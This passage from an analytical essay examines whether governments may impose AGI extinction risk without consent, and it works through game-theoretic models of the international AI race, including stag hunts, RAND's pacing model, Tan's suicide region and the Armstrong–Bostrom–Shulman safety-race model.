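Public health and safety rules suggest how much risk governments think they may impose. In the 1960s, when American schools still commonly required smallpox vaccination, the vaccine killed about one in a million people who received it for the first time. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. That is about one in two million a year, or one in 40,000 over 50 years. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38 percent, is about 150 times the 50-year reactor limit and 3,800 times the vaccine's risk. A 10 percent risk is 100,000 times the vaccine's risk.

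Roads are a harder case for the argument. An American has about a 1 percent chance of eventually dying in a road accident, and pedestrians and children never agreed to that risk. But people can reduce their own risk by driving less or more carefully, and voters can demand lower speed limits. Society also survives each crash and can change its rules about cars. No one can opt out of human extinction, and no one would be left to correct the mistake. The comparison still suggests that the limit for imposed risks is closer to 1 percent than to one in a million when the benefits are large and widely shared, but a 50 percent risk is far above both.

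A defender of building AGI could reply that everyone would agree to it if they thought clearly about their own interests. If AGI raised each person's life expectancy from 40 more years to several hundred, nobody would have grounds to object beforehand. But people's interests differ. An 85-year-old has much less to lose than a child, and some people care more about humanity's survival than about a longer life. Also, even if people would agree, that doesn't mean they have. Doctors rely on hypothetical agreement when a patient is unconscious and needs urgent surgery, because they can't ask or wait. Governments could ask their citizens about AGI, and nobody has shown that humanity will die out within the next few years without it.

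The defender could also point out that some people will die because of restraint they never agreed to, such as cancer patients who die during a pause that delays a cure. The usual answer is that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to help them, so it may decline to build a risky technology that would have saved lives. This justifies a government's decision not to build AGI itself better than it justifies a ban on private projects, since a government that stops a company from offering a cure is doing more than failing to help. But regulators already keep untested drugs off the market until trials show that they are reasonably safe, and some patients die waiting. Most people accept this, even though an untested drug endangers only those who take it.

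### What opinion polls can show

In October 2025, a Yahoo News/YouGov poll found that 53 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly.

These results make it hard to claim that the public has tacitly accepted the risk, but they do not show that most people want a ban. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may want only stricter testing, and someone who thinks it will destroy humanity in a thousand years may not mind if development continues this decade. "Somewhat likely" could also mean 10 percent to one person and 60 percent to another.

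To find out whether people consent, a pollster would have to describe the whole gamble, for example by asking whether they would accept a 10 percent chance that everyone dies within ten years in return for a 90 percent chance of curing most diseases. It would also help to ask what they would choose if another country might build AGI anyway, since some people who reject the gamble might then accept it. Small changes in wording can change the answers a great deal, particularly when people have never thought about the subject.

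Even a perfect poll could only measure opinion. If 60 percent of people accepted the risk of extinction, they would have consented only for themselves, and the other 40 percent would still face a risk they had refused. Majorities can legitimately decide many questions for everyone, but it is much less clear that they can decide whether a minority should face a large chance of death.

### Whether a government can consent for its people

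Elected governments sometimes risk their citizens' lives without asking each of them, as when they conscript soldiers or go to war. During the Cold War, several democracies threatened to use nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and accepted some chance of a war that would have killed much of their population. Someone who thinks those governments acted legitimately can't say that a democracy may never take such a risk.

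Winning an election doesn't give a government unlimited authority. Its authority to risk everyone's lives by building AGI would be stronger if it had told voters about the risk, the opposition had been free to argue against taking it, and the legislature had voted on it. A government that let private companies build AGI without any such decision would have a much weaker claim to public consent. In either case, children and future generations could not vote. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that people should not impose conditions on later generations that they could not accept themselves. This principle is hard to apply to extinction, because the later generations would never exist to live under those conditions.

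Getting consent from foreigners is a bigger problem. About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote there, so even a unanimous American referendum would not give the American government permission to risk their lives. Their own governments could consent for them, for example through a treaty, although many of those governments are not elected. International law may also give foreigners some protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it could in theory require precautionary regulation of AI, because scientists have not settled how dangerous the technology is.

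A government might answer that it may endanger foreigners in self-defence. Self-defence could justify some risk if another country were about to build a dangerous AGI and building one first would reduce the danger, but it would not justify building AGI simply to grow richer. The lack of consent is therefore a less decisive objection when a government believes somebody else will impose the same risk anyway, though it remains a powerful one when the government has no rivals.

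### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Governments have faced a possible choice between military advantage and human survival before. In 1942, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer warned Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, that a bomb might get hot enough to make hydrogen in the oceans or nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion, according to Nautilus's retelling of Compton's later account. If each reaction set off more, the fusion could spread around the planet.

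In 1959, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. People usually also cite the interview for the claims that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition was more than about three in a million, and that calculations showed it was slightly lower.

There are good reasons to doubt the number. The limit comes from an article by Buck, a novelist, reporting what one man remembered 17 years later. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and describes it as the calculated risk rather than a limit. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the physicist H. C. Dudley took the figure of three in a million from Buck's article and repeated it more than a decade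 later. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Bethe had sounded a little less certain soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

If Compton did set that limit, he was extraordinarily cautious. In terms of expected value, giving up the bomb over a three-in-a-million risk of extinction makes sense only if extinction is about 330,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb, and Compton believed that giving it up might mean a Nazi victory. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is more than a thousand times his limit. His remark contradicts the view that a country should accept a large risk of extinction to keep a hostile power from winning. But he made it knowing that the atmosphere had not caught fire and that Germany had lost. He never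 had to give up the bomb to keep to his limit, and no one had asked the public what limit it would accept.

The physicists could also answer their question without testing a bomb. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose, mainly as radiation, and found that the losses were larger, so the reaction would die out. They also found that a further energy loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with much larger bombs than they were considering. But even careful scientists probably make a serious error in more than three calculations in a million, so a calculation can't by itself establish a risk that low. Independent checks can reduce the chance of error, though, and the basic physics was well understood.

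Nobody can do a similar calculation for AGI, because there is no accepted theory to base it on. Anyone who applies Compton's limit to AGI should therefore oppose building it until such a theory exists, which might take decades or never happen. Someone who accepts a higher limit would have to say what it is and why billions of other people should be bound by it.

Compton's choice was also simpler than it would have been if ignition had been likely. A German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere just as easily as an American one, so abandoning the American project would have saved humanity only if the Germans had also abandoned theirs or failed to finish it.

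## How a rival who may build changes the calculation

In 2026 the online commentator Hunter Ash argued that a country should not hold back from building AGI unless its P(doom) is "well north of 50%". Ash has no sympathy with campaigns for AI safety, but he assumed for the sake of argument that their fears were justified. Nuclear deterrence works, he wrote, because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and a rival that fires first expects retaliation. If AGI is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it is equivalent to firing it, so a country that keeps its promise not to build has nothing to retaliate with if a rival builds AGI in secret and manages to control it.

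*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on LessWrong in August 2026, responds to Ash with a payoff table. Under the table's assumptions, Ash is right that a country does better by building if it is certain its rival will build. But if the rival might refrain, 50 percent is the right threshold only under particular assumptions about how bad doom is and how much the country trusts its rival.

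### Four possible outcomes

Suppose two countries each decide whether to build AGI. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get zero. If one builds and keeps control, it gets *W* and the other gets *L*, which is negative because the winner uses its AI to take things from the loser. If the builder loses control, both get *D*.

If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or stop anyone from building one. The risk of doom is therefore *q* whether one country builds or both do. (If the loser's AI could also cause doom, a second project would add to the risk, and refraining might be better whatever the rival did. Game theorists call this a harmony game.) The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

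| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country refrains** | 0 | (1 − *q*)*L* + *qD* |
| **Country builds** | (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* | (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *qD* |

If the rival refrains, refraining is better once *q* exceeds

*W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

This is the break-even risk for a government without rivals, except that *W* now includes whatever the winner can take from the loser. If the rival builds, the country has to compare the two payoffs in the right-hand column. Subtracting the upper one from the lower one shows that building is better by

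(1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*)/2

*D* cancels out because the country faces the same chance of doom whether or not it builds. The difference between building and not building is positive at every risk below 100 percent, so a country that is certain its rival will build should build too.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

The post's author thinks it is conservative to assume that doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. With *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *D* = −9, the break-even risk is 10 percent. The next table shows a country's payoffs at three levels of risk.

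| Risk of doom | Neither builds | Country builds alone | Both build | Country refrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| 50% | 0 | −4.00 | −4.50 | −5.00 |
| 95% | 0 | −8.50 | −8.55 | −8.60 |

At a 5 percent risk, each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds, yet both would prefer that neither build. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 0.95 for building would end it, just as the pact ended the same dilemma for the two bakeries that opened on Sundays.

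At 50 percent, a country that builds alone expects −4, so it would rather refrain if its rival refrains. If its rival builds, it would rather build too, because it then expects −4.5 instead of −5. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each can catch only a rabbit alone, so each goes after the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. The game has two equilibria, one in which both countries refrain and one in which both build, and both countries prefer the first. It is also a stag hunt at 95 percent.

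The author finds the same pattern in nuclear war. In the post's example, both sides get zero if neither fires. If one country strikes first, it gets −2 because its victim retaliates, and the victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4, since each has destroyed some of the other's weapons. Ash is right that a country without AGI can't retaliate against one that has it. But a country that sees a high risk of doom doesn't need the threat of retaliation to deter it, because the danger comes from its own AI.

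If the rival refrains from building AGI, Ash's threshold of 50 percent is correct when doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is 99 times as bad, which the author finds plausible, the threshold is 1 percent. One commenter objected that the gain from winning might be larger than the loss from doom, because a winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. If so, the threshold would be above 50 percent, possibly far above.

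Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if both governments see the danger. Suppose that, with the same payoffs, the United States puts the risk at 50 percent and China puts it at 5 percent. China then does better by building, whether or not the United States builds. If the American government knows this, it builds as well, even though it expects a payoff of −4.5 from the race and would get zero if neither country built.

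Some countries might even prefer a race to a world without AGI. A country with an 80 percent chance of finishing first would, at a 5 percent risk, expect

0.95 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.45 = 0.12

from a race, so it would turn down even a perfectly enforced ban. Both countries might do so if the loser shared some of AGI's benefits, such as new medicines. If these were worth 1 to each country, *W* would rise to 2 and *L* to zero. Both would then prefer a race to no AGI at risks below 10 percent. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma between 10 and about 18 percent, and in a stag hunt above that.

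### Models that leave out doom

Some writers conclude that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma at any level of danger because they leave extinction out of the payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's payoff in the arms race is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses for safety while its rival continues must lose by this measure, however dangerous AI is. The paper justifies this measure on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a prospective one. Governments may think this way, but the model can't show that they are right to race, because it assumes that relative power matters more than survival.

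Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could start a war between great powers or end with nobody in control of the AI. States that put survival first should therefore want to cooperate if they can trust each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the benefit of winning, and likewise concludes that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium.

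The fact that companies and countries are racing doesn't prove that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that sees its neighbours pulling in horses learns what the neighbours believe, but not what is in the horses.

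### How sure a country must be of its rival

In a stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on how likely its rival is to refrain. The LessWrong post doesn't calculate how likely is likely enough, but its payoffs are all that the calculation needs. Let *r* be the probability that the rival refrains, and let losing be as bad as winning is good, so that *L* = −*W*. If the rival refrains, the country gains *q*|*D*| − (1 − *q*)*W* by refraining too. If the rival builds, refraining costs the country (1 − *q*)*W*. Refraining is therefore better when

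*r* × [*q*|*D*| − (1 − *q*)*W*] > (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*)*W*

which simplifies to

*r* > (1 − *q*)*W* / (*q*|*D*|)

The table gives the smallest probability of the rival's restraint that justifies a country's own.

| Risk of doom | Doom as bad as winning is good | Doom 9 times as bad | Doom 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never enough | Never enough | 19% |
| 25% | Never enough | 33% | 3% |
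| 50% | 100% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

If winning is worth 1 and doom is worth -9, a government that puts the risk of doom at 95 percent should refrain from building unless it is more than 99.4 percent sure that its rival will build. The defender of racing who pointed to the remaining 5 percent of cases was right that it matters who wins in them. But compared with staying out, building gains the government only 0.05 if the rival also builds, and loses it 8.5 if the rival refrains.

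The same formula gives the lowest risk at which restraint makes sense for a given level of trust:

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *r*|*D*|)

This is the break-even risk with |*D*| multiplied by *r*, because refraining prevents doom only if the rival also refrains. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent for a country that thinks its rival has about a one in nine chance of refraining. Ash's figure could therefore suit a government that deeply distrusts its rival, but a government with more trust should refrain at a much lower risk.

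The author correctly notes that the break-even risk against a rival who refrains doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. But the worse losing would be, the more confident a country must be that its rival will refrain before it refrains too. If losing were as bad as doom, with *L* and *D* both at −9, the required probability would rise from 33 to 71 percent at a 25 percent risk, from 11 to 38 percent at a 50 percent risk, and from 0.6 to 2.9 percent at a 95 percent risk. Fear of a hostile victor is a serious reason to demand more assurance, although it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

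How confident a country must be that its rival will refrain also depends on its own chance of winning a race. With the original payoffs and a 25 percent risk, a country with a 20 percent chance of winning must be 17 percent confident, while its rival, with an 80 percent chance, must be 44 percent confident. The leader gives up more by refraining, so it is harder to persuade. These calculations assume that one country's choice doesn't affect the other's. If a country's restraint makes its rival more likely to refrain, it can start with less confidence.

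*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026) studies the role of trust in a race between two firms, either of which can stop at any time. The model may also apply to states. As the firms advance their technology, they raise the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' earnings. Neither knows whether the other is rational, and an irrational firm never stops. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

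Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. According to *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), better information about a rival can therefore make matters worse initially, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Firms return to stopping early only when detection becomes fast enough.

### Slower development instead of none

Two countries that intend to build AGI still have to choose how carefully to do it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this choice. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI first and gets a benefit, *A*. The other gets a smaller benefit, *B*, from using the technology later.

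Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which diverts resources from reducing risks. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, *c*, from the catastrophic risks that haste creates.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
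|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

By accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and pays *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *c* is larger than the gain, there are two equilibria, one in which both countries keep to the baseline and one in which both accelerate. Both countries prefer the baseline. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. Against a rival that accelerates, a country always does better by accelerating, because it faces *c* either way.

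Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Since the first-mover advantage is 80, its expected prize rises by 0.3 × 80 = 24. The baseline therefore becomes stable once the cost of haste, *c*, exceeds 24, though the report's summary of the result might suggest that *c* has to exceed the whole 80.

In RAND's model, the cautious choice is to develop AGI more slowly, so somebody always builds it. The model includes no loss from catastrophe when AGI is built at this slower, baseline pace. Someone who thinks that even careful development is dangerous could subtract the same expected loss from every cell of the payoff matrix, but this wouldn't change either country's best response.

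The choice in this model therefore depends on how much danger haste *adds*, which can't be inferred from a high P(doom). A government that puts the risk of doom at 94 percent with careful development and 95 percent with haste has much less reason to slow down than one that puts the two risks at 10 and 30 percent. The first government is far more pessimistic and may have a strong reason not to build AGI at all, but RAND's model doesn't include that option.

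### Choosing a pace more than once

Countries can change their pace as development continues. In the repeated version of RAND's model, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. If they commit to one pace until AGI arrives, these earnings can keep them careful. If *c* is 10, which would make the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the baseline is stable when it earns a country at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would.

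Countries can also threaten each other with what game theorists call a grim trigger, in which both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If ordinary AI earns the same at either pace, a country that breaks the agreement gets a head start for only one round. The baseline is stable if *c* exceeds the gain from accelerating alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in that round. At a 10 percent chance, *c* has to exceed only 2.4, so a cost of 10 is enough. At a 50 percent chance, *c* has to exceed 12, so the agreement fails at a cost of 10. Such threats therefore work worst when both countries expect AGI very soon.

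Concealment also weakens the threat. If a country could hide its acceleration for six rounds, there would be a 47 percent chance of AGI arriving during its head start, even if the chance in each round were only 10 percent. The cost of haste would then have to exceed about 11 to keep the agreement stable. Abraham and colleagues therefore regard verification as essential in both versions of the game.

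### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance researcher, thinks no catastrophe is large enough to deter countries once a race is under way. In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two countries close to AGI each decide when to deploy it. Waiting gives a country time for safety research, which lowers *q*, but also gives its rival a chance to deploy first.

Let *V* be the value of an AGI that stays under control and *I* the cost of deploying it. If the country that deploys first takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

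Leader: (1 − *q*)*V* − *q*|*D*| − *I*

Follower: −*q*|*D*|

Each country wants to lead when the leader's payoff is larger. The expected loss from doom appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, and leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/(1 − *q*). Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. But deploying AGI has a positive expected value only above what he calls the survival threshold,

*V* = (*I* + *q*|*D*|) / (1 − *q*)

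Between the two thresholds is the "suicide region", where countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

Suppose *q* is 50 percent, *I* is 1 and |*D*| is 10. The preemption threshold is then 2 and the survival threshold is 12. If *V* is 6, the leader expects −3 and the follower expects −5, so each country would rather lead. If |*D*| rises to 100, the survival threshold rises to 102 but the preemption threshold stays at 2.

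This is why Tan says that a larger catastrophe widens the suicide region. Countries don't deploy earlier than before, but deployment is now a losing gamble at more values of *V*. A higher *probability* of doom does deter deployment somewhat. If *q* rises from 50 to 95 percent, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to 20, because the leader is less likely to get the prize. That makes little difference if a controlled AGI would be worth thousands of times what it costs to deploy.

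Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan says that nobody would normally build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. He argues that states will race at such odds because they see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. His model doesn't depend on this assumption. When the leader's AGI stays under control, the follower's payoff is zero rather than negative, and countries still race because the leader's payoff is so much larger.

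### Why Tan and RAND disagree

Both models imply that a country should hurry if its rival is certain to hurry. Tan says they reach different conclusions because countries in RAND's model choose before the race begins, when cooperation is still possible, whereas countries in his model are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. He therefore compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys.

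Including that possibility turns the suicide region into a stag hunt. If *V* is again 6 and both countries get zero when neither ever deploys, a country that deploys alone gets −3, and one that waits while its rival deploys gets −5. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, each expects −4. Waiting is now the best response to a rival who waits, and this holds throughout the suicide region because deploying there is worth less than zero by definition. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the range in which mutual restraint can be an equilibrium.

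Tan has a good reply if *V* is likely to keep rising. Suppose both countries expect it to pass 12, where deploying alone becomes profitable. Each then expects its rival to deploy at that point, leaving it with a payoff of −5. It would do better to deploy slightly earlier and accept a payoff just below zero. But its rival can reason the same way and deploy earlier still. This reasoning repeats until *V* is down to 2, where leading and following are equally bad. An agreement to wait can therefore collapse long before either country would want to deploy for its own sake.

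Safety research could cause the same problem, because it lowers the survival threshold over time. Countries that expect AGI to be safe enough in five years have a reason to deploy it in four. But this argument only works if they expect a time when one of them would want to deploy even if the other wouldn't. If doom is so bad that neither country ever expects such a time, the size of the catastrophe deters both, and they can keep waiting.

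Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that sufficiently high risk rules out endless racing. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes that level, and more likely as the gap grows. If the risk of disaster, the pace of safety progress and the firms' continuing earnings are all low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that respond to the current state of the race. At intermediate values, keeping pace with safety is also an equilibrium, and at high values it is the only one. These firms earn money throughout and can slow down at any time, whereas Tan's countries make a single irreversible choice. Keeping pace with safety becomes harder if firms can hide their newest systems from each other.

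The disagreement affects what to expect after a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan predicts that such an accident would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of a loss that cancels out when comparing racing with holding back. In RAND's model, an accident could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game if it convinced both governments that haste was more dangerous than they had thought, though they would still have to trust each other to slow down.

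### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes changing the payoffs in two ways. One is to require the leader to put up a large deposit before deploying AGI, which it would forfeit if it launched without an independent safety certificate. The money has to be taken in advance because nobody would be alive to collect a fine after the disaster. By his formula, a deposit of twice |*D*| would make the leader take account of the loss to both countries. In the example with |*D*| = 10, this raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 22, the same threshold a planner acting for both countries would use.

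Tan concedes that no country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. A deposit of 4 would raise the threshold to 6. In his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the AI proves misaligned, but in his text, the leader loses it after any uncertified launch. Under that stricter rule, raising the threshold to 22 would take a deposit of 10, half the deposit the formula requires. Either rule needs an institution that can take and keep the money of two rival powers, and an institution that strong could probably enforce a ban.

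The other remedy is to promise the follower part of the prize. If the follower gets a share *S*, the preemption threshold becomes

*V* = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *q*)]

A share of about 45 percent raises it to 22 in the same example. With equal shares, nobody has a reason to go first, because the leader also pays for deployment. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share. A promise to share is easiest to believe when the winner would not dominate the loser, but then there is less reason to race.

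*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds a voluntary scheme to Tan's model. The scheme would use some of the surplus from the race to pay for faster safety research, which would lower the survival threshold. But if the winner still takes everything, the two thresholds meet only when *q* falls to zero.

### When the two sides carry different risks

In Tan's basic model, the follower faces the same risk as the leader. Suppose instead that a country's own AI has a risk of doom *q*₁ and its rival's has a risk *q*₂. What the country gains by leading instead of following is then

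(1 − *q*₁)*V* − *I* + (*q*₂ − *q*₁)|*D*|

The size of the catastrophe now drops out of the calculation only if the two risks are equal. Tan calls the last term a "saviour premium" because it gives a country that believes it is safer than its rival an extra reason to go first. This reason becomes stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. If *I* = 1, |*D*| = 10, and the risk is 50 percent for a country's own AI and 60 percent for its rival's, the country should be willing to lead however little a controlled AGI is worth. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as people who have justified their own projects in this way.

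Tan doesn't work through the opposite case, in which a country knows that its AI is more dangerous than its rival's. The last term is then negative. If the country's risk is 60 percent and its rival's is 50 percent, its preemption threshold is 5 when |*D*| is 10 and 27.5 when |*D*| is 100. A larger catastrophe does deter this country, because letting the rival go first makes doom less likely.

The LessWrong post concludes that a country should always build if its rival does, but this conclusion also fails when the two projects carry different risks. With *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *D* = −9, if the rival's project has a 50 percent risk, the country should stay out when its own project's risk is above 60 percent. If the rival's risk is 95 percent, the threshold rises to 96 percent. When both projects are very dangerous, a difference in risk of little more than a percentage point can therefore outweigh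 the benefit of winning.

The harm may also be unequal. Extinction would be equally bad for both countries, but a smaller disaster might begin in the leader's power grid or hospitals. The extra damage to the leader would not cancel out, so it would be a reason to wait.

Two rival governments may each think their own AI project is the safer one. At least one of them is wrong, but both then have more reason to race than if they thought the risks were equal. If they agreed about whose AI was safer, the less careful government might have good reason to let the other go first.

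## What joining a race adds to the risk and what it can win

Restraint is hardest to defend when a rival will build AGI whatever anyone else does. A government can rarely be certain of that, but if it were, staying out would not remove the risk of extinction from the rival's project. Staying out would help only if a second project would make extinction more likely, and it would give up any chance of winning. The government therefore has to compare the risk its project would add with what it could gain by winning.

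### The added-risk rule

Let *q*₁ now stand for the risk of doom if only the rival builds, *q*₂ for the risk if both countries build, and *w* for the country's chance of finishing first. A country that stays out expects

(1 − *q*₁)*L* + *q*₁*D*

and a country that joins expects

(1 − *q*₂)[*wW* + (1 − *w*)*L*] + *q*₂*D*

Subtracting the second payoff from the first shows that staying out is better when

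(*q*₂ − *q*₁)(*L* − *D*) > (1 − *q*₂) × *w* × (*W* − *L*)

The left side is the added risk multiplied by how much worse doom is than losing. The right side is the chance that joining leads to a safe victory, multiplied by how much better winning is than losing.

The rule and figures below are simple arithmetic, not a published result, and use the payoffs from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, where winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9. If the country has an even chance of finishing first, it should stay out when its project would add more than (1 − *q*₂)/8 to the risk, where *q*₂ is the total risk if it joins. That threshold is 6.25 percentage points if the total risk is 50 percent, and about 0.6 of a point if it is 95 percent. If the total risk is 10 percent, the country should join, because the threshold is 11.25 points and its project can't add more risk than the total.

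The threshold falls as the total risk rises because there is less left to win. If the total risk is 95 percent, an even chance of winning the race matters only in the other 5 percent of cases, so a small increase in the risk of doom cancels the benefit.

The adviser in the earlier example thought that an American project would raise the risk from 45 to 50 percent. That 5-point increase is below the 6.25-point threshold, so if she were certain that China would build, she should recommend building too. A country should accept less added risk if it is less likely to win. If she gave the United States only a 30 percent chance of finishing first, the threshold would fall to 3.75 points and she should recommend staying out.

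If losing the race is as bad as doom, the left side of the rule is zero. Staying out is then never justified, however much risk joining adds, as long as the country has any chance of a safe victory.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a similar threshold for pausing while a rival races. In one case, two evenly matched states compete in a winner-take-all race, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper's formula then implies that a state should pause if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold to 2.2 times, because extra speed then adds less to a state's chances of winning.

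In that model, however, the leader has more reason to pause than the laggard. A leader that would win 88 percent of races at equal speed should pause once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, while the laggard should pause only at about 16 times. This is because a country that pauses in the model can still win. If the countries are evenly matched, the one that pauses wins 18 percent of the time, and its AI is then perfectly safe. A leader can therefore slow down and probably still finish first, whereas a country that abandons its project gives up any chance of winning.

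### If each project is a separate danger

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares several powers taking the gamble to "global Russian roulette". In Russian roulette, every extra pull of the trigger adds to the danger. Suppose that each country's AI independently has a chance *q* of causing doom, even if it comes second. The risk is *q* if only the rival builds and 1 − (1 − *q*)² if both do, so joining adds *q*(1 − *q*). Putting this into the rule and dividing both sides by 1 − *q* shows that staying out is better when

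*q*(*L* − *D*) > (1 − *q*) × *w* × (*W* − *L*)

With the same assumed payoffs and an even chance of winning, this becomes 8*q* > 1 − *q*, which is true when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

| Risk from each AI | Risk if both build | Payoff from staying out while the rival builds | Payoff from building too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | −1.40 | −0.88 |
| 10% | 19% | −1.80 | −1.71 |
| 50% | 75% | −5.00 | −6.75 |
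| 95% | 99.75% | −8.60 | −8.98 |

If its rival refrains, a country also does better by refraining once *q* is above 10 percent. Above 1/9 (about 11 percent), it should therefore refrain whatever the rival does. This makes it a harmony game, in which neither country needs to trust the other. A rival that builds anyway must see less danger, or care less about it, than the payoffs imply.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two projects' risks are independent. If alignment is so difficult that any AGI built in the next few decades would end in doom, one project is as deadly as two, and joining changes nothing. Only the cases where alignment is easier than that matter to the decision, and the threshold of 1/9 applies to the risk from each AI in those cases.

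Two governments can agree about the risk from a single AI and still be right to make opposite choices about joining a race. Suppose both put that risk at 50 percent. The first thinks there is a 40 percent chance that alignment is hopeless and that, if it isn't, each AI has a one in six chance of causing doom. It should stay out, because one in six is more than one in nine. The second thinks there is a 45 percent chance that alignment is hopeless and that, if it isn't, each AI has a one in eleven chance of causing doom. It should join, because one in eleven is less than one in nine.

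A second AI adds its own risk only if it gets a chance to do harm, and it won't if the winner stops everyone else from building one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that the race ends with the first superintelligence, and lists this among its model's limitations. People who expect a decisive victory therefore have good reason to ignore the loser's AI, but those who doubt that winning would be decisive should worry about both AIs and expect a smaller prize.

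### How competition reduces safety

A second project can add risk even if only the winner's AI matters, because each side may cut back on safety to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work on this problem follows. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

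A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Reducing safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when

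*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

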